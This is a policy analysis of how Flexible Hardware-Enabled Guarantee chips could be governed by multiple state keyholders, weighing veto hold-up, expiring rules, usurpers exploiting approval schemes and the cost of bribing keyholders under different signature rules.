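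### Rules that expire

FlexHEG chips, which contain sealed guarantee processors, could enforce rules that several states agree on. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie work out how those states might use veto power over compute as bargaining leverage against one another.

In the basic version, the approvers are a few major states or blocs. All of them must sign any change to the rules, so that no group of states can use the chips to advance its own politics. Smaller states could share one seat. Unanimity gives each approver a veto over new rules but no power to stop chips that follow the old ones. The veto helps a usurper whose country is an approver, because after a self-coup the leader could block any new rule against training military models to obey one person.

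Each version of the rules also expires, at first after one month and later perhaps after three. The deadline makes everyone install security fixes and any new restrictions, but a chip without valid rules locks down. An approver who refuses to sign the next version therefore threatens every chip in the system, and could "extract excessive concessions from others".

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current rules without agreeing on new ones. If one signature is enough, nobody can use the deadline as a threat. But one state can then cheat by publicly agreeing to a stricter version, secretly extending the old one, and continuing to use the old rules in some of its data centers. Chips running on the extension could not detect that a newer version existed.

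Requiring a majority makes this harder, but it allows hold-up again when there are few approvers. With three approvers, two must sign, so any two can block an extension and make demands of the third. If they carried out the threat, they would lose their own chips too, unless they signed an extension and kept it from reaching the third state.

A technical fix might stop the cheating. Each approver's signing key could be kept inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting versions. A single signature could then extend the rules without allowing secret extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

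### A state that no longer needs permission

In the worst case they describe, a state finds a way around the limits on its own chips and can then refuse to sign anything for the others. Its own machines keep working, while everyone else's lock down or stay under rules that no longer bind it. An ordinary hold-up ends when someone meets the demand, but this state might prefer not to settle at all.

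In Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival blocs, keeping the agreement is worth 1. In their main example, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both blocs with nothing. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.35 times a bloc's chance of winning. If one bloc's chance is 60 percent, breaking the agreement is worth 0.81, and both blocs do better to stay. At 80 percent it is worth 1.08, and that bloc would leave. The ability to freeze a rival's chips could raise a bloc's chance of winning by that much.

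They think agreements that only verify what chips are doing may be more stable, because a betrayed state can respond at once. But if a leader no longer cares about being caught, such an agreement does nothing to stop that leader's chips.

### What a usurper gains from each remedy

Most ways of limiting hold-up make approval easier to get or harder to withdraw, and someone seizing power benefits from both.

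| Remedy | How it limits hold-up | What it gives a usurper |
|---|---|---|
| A majority can extend the current rules | One approver can't lock everyone's chips | Friendly states can keep the chips running after others object |
| One approver can extend them | No approver can use the deadline as a threat | A usurper who controls one approver needs no one else |
| Any one major state can grant operating licences | The operator can turn to another state | One friendly state is enough, and it may be the usurper's own |
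| A baseline of computing that chips always allow | A refusal does less damage | Small models and small training jobs, whatever the keyholders decide |
| Approval that nobody can withdraw | Keyholders can't reopen the bargain | Every model approved before the coup |
| Rules that can only become looser | Nobody can impose a new burden | No one can add a restriction once the danger is clear |

If any one state can license an operator, no single state has a veto. Under the Shapley value, an operator that needs only one of three states keeps three quarters of the gain, compared with one quarter if it needs all three. The operator keeps more because it can turn to another state if one refuses, but a usurper could do the same.

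The baseline would be a stricter set of rules that a chip returned to when its current rules expired. Under the baseline, chips in a small enough cluster with little network capacity could run anything. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no group of states could use the chips to censor small models everywhere. It would also make a veto less frightening, because a refusal would stop frontier research but let most other work continue. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early chips. The size limit would need regular review, because better software lets a small cluster do more each year.

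Another approach is to let the approvers replace a member who abuses the veto. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who first proposed these chips, calls for a system in which a quorum can change the quorum. That would allow the removal of an obstructive keyholder, but a usurper who had won over the quorum could use the same procedure to expel the honest ones. Petrie and Aarne note that different updates could need approval from different parties, so the hardware could require more signatures to change the list of approvers than to change a rule.

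Davidad also wants updates that permanently rule out certain future policies. States could then promise never to use the rules against one another's chips, and nobody would have to trust the promise. But "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" is hard to write in a form that a chip can check. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first versions of the technology probably can't include key parts of Davidad's original vision, for political as well as technical reasons.

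Davidad's requirement that nobody have a secret way to shut down an owner's work would help a usurper much less. If keyholders had to publish every refusal and what they had asked for, they would be embarrassed to demand a trade concession for a routine approval, but they would probably welcome the publicity if they were asking for the release of imprisoned judges.

### Demanding an election

A keyholder can use its veto to demand money, but also to demand that a usurper reopen parliament. Sastry and colleagues recommend that laws on compute limit what regulators may demand and provide for judicial review and public reports. Such a law could forbid keyholders to attach conditions to their approval, but a complete ban would shield a coup leader from their demands as well as an honest company. A better law would list the permitted conditions in advance, such as holding a scheduled election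 or restoring dismissed judges, and forbid all others. The host country's courts couldn't be the only ones to enforce it, because a coup leader might control them.

A leader who expects to go to prison after losing a fair election won't trade office for any amount of compute. Keyholders have a better chance with smaller demands that the leader can survive and outsiders can check, such as releasing a prisoner or letting the legislature meet. They should grant a short licence after each step, because signing for a year in return for a promise of elections would give up their leverage before the leader has done anything.

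The leader will also ask whether the keyholders would carry out their threat. Suppose an ally values restoring elections at 10 points, and each week of a shutdown does it 3 points of harm through lost trade and public anger at home. The ally can bear three weeks. A leader who can last four weeks has no reason to give in, and an ally that knows this may never start the shutdown.

The threat to refuse a licence is even less credible if hospitals use the same chips as the leader's security services, because refusal could harm patients within hours and the keyholders would be blamed. A usurper could exploit this by moving hospital systems into the data centers that matter most to the regime.

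Keyholders can threaten more convincingly if they can block only some uses of compute. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating chips for AI research from chips that run finished models, and applying the veto only to the first group. A refusal would then block the next model while hospitals kept working. If that cut the ally's losses from 3 a week to 0.5, the ally could hold out for 20 weeks. The drawback is that the police and the army could also keep using any model they already had.

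The chips alone can't separate hospital computing from police computing. Aarne and Petrie point out that whether a computation is harmful often depends on what someone does with the result. A search for software flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. People would have to separate the users themselves, for example by giving hospitals their own buildings and licences before any crisis. Hospitals could also keep a second supplier whose chips need different signatures. Either arrangement costs money every year, and a government planning to stay in power illegally would have good reason to call it wasteful.

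### Buying signatures

A would-be usurper can also bribe the keyholders, and needs to pay only the cheapest authorised set. Suppose the seven holders would sell their signatures at these invented prices, in millions of dollars: L1 for 40, L2 for 10, the head of government for 30, the court officer for 20, the citizen panel for 5, the ally for 100 and the international body for 15. The table shows the cost of a bribe and the share of the gain that an honest operator keeps under each of the four rules from the seven-holder example.

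| Rule | Operator's share of the gain | Cheapest authorised set | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 50% | L2, C, P, I | $50 million |
| Grouped | 49% | L2, P, I | $30 million |
| Weighted, 6 of 9 votes | 40% | L2, G, C, P, I | $80 million |
| 6-of-7 | 25% | Everyone except A | $120 million |

The rules that are most expensive for a briber to corrupt also leave the operator most exposed to hold-up. The grouped rule protects the operator almost as well as 4-of-7, but it is the cheapest to corrupt.

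The ally appears in none of the cheapest sets, so making it ten times harder to bribe would not change these prices. Raising the international body's price from $15 million to $50 million would more than double the cost under the grouped rule, to $65 million. Designers would get more protection from vetting the cheapest member of each group and paying that person better than from focusing on the most prestigious keyholder. Adding a holder to an existing group never raises the price of the cheapest set, and lowers it if the new holder is cheaper to bribe than everyone already in the group.

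Price alone won't stop someone who expects to gain a whole country, which is worth far more than $120 million. The difficulty of making the deals may matter more. *Collective hold-up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2023) models a buyer who needs the support of a certain number of people and approaches them one at a time. If the sellers can name their own terms, the last one needed can take everything the buyer stands to gain. Each seller therefore wants to be last, so they hold out and the buying stalls. Requiring a larger majority makes the delay worse. If the buyer can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, the deals go through without delay.

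When the buyer is planning a coup, keyholders who hold out for more help everyone else by delaying it. But Iaryczower and Oliveros assume that everyone knows how many supporters the buyer still needs. A briber who works in secret can tell each keyholder that nobody else has signed yet, and a head of government who can threaten as well as pay can come close to making take-it-or-leave-it offers. An honest operator usually negotiates openly with keyholders who know how close the run is to approval. Holding out may therefore mostly delay legitimate work.

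Regular hold-up would also make bribery easier to hide. If keyholders usually get something for their signatures, such as a fee or research contract, a payment from a usurper looks like ordinary business. Designers could give keyholders fixed pay from a fund that the operator can't cut, and forbid them to take anything else from anyone who needs their approval. An unexplained payment would then be a reason to suspend the key.
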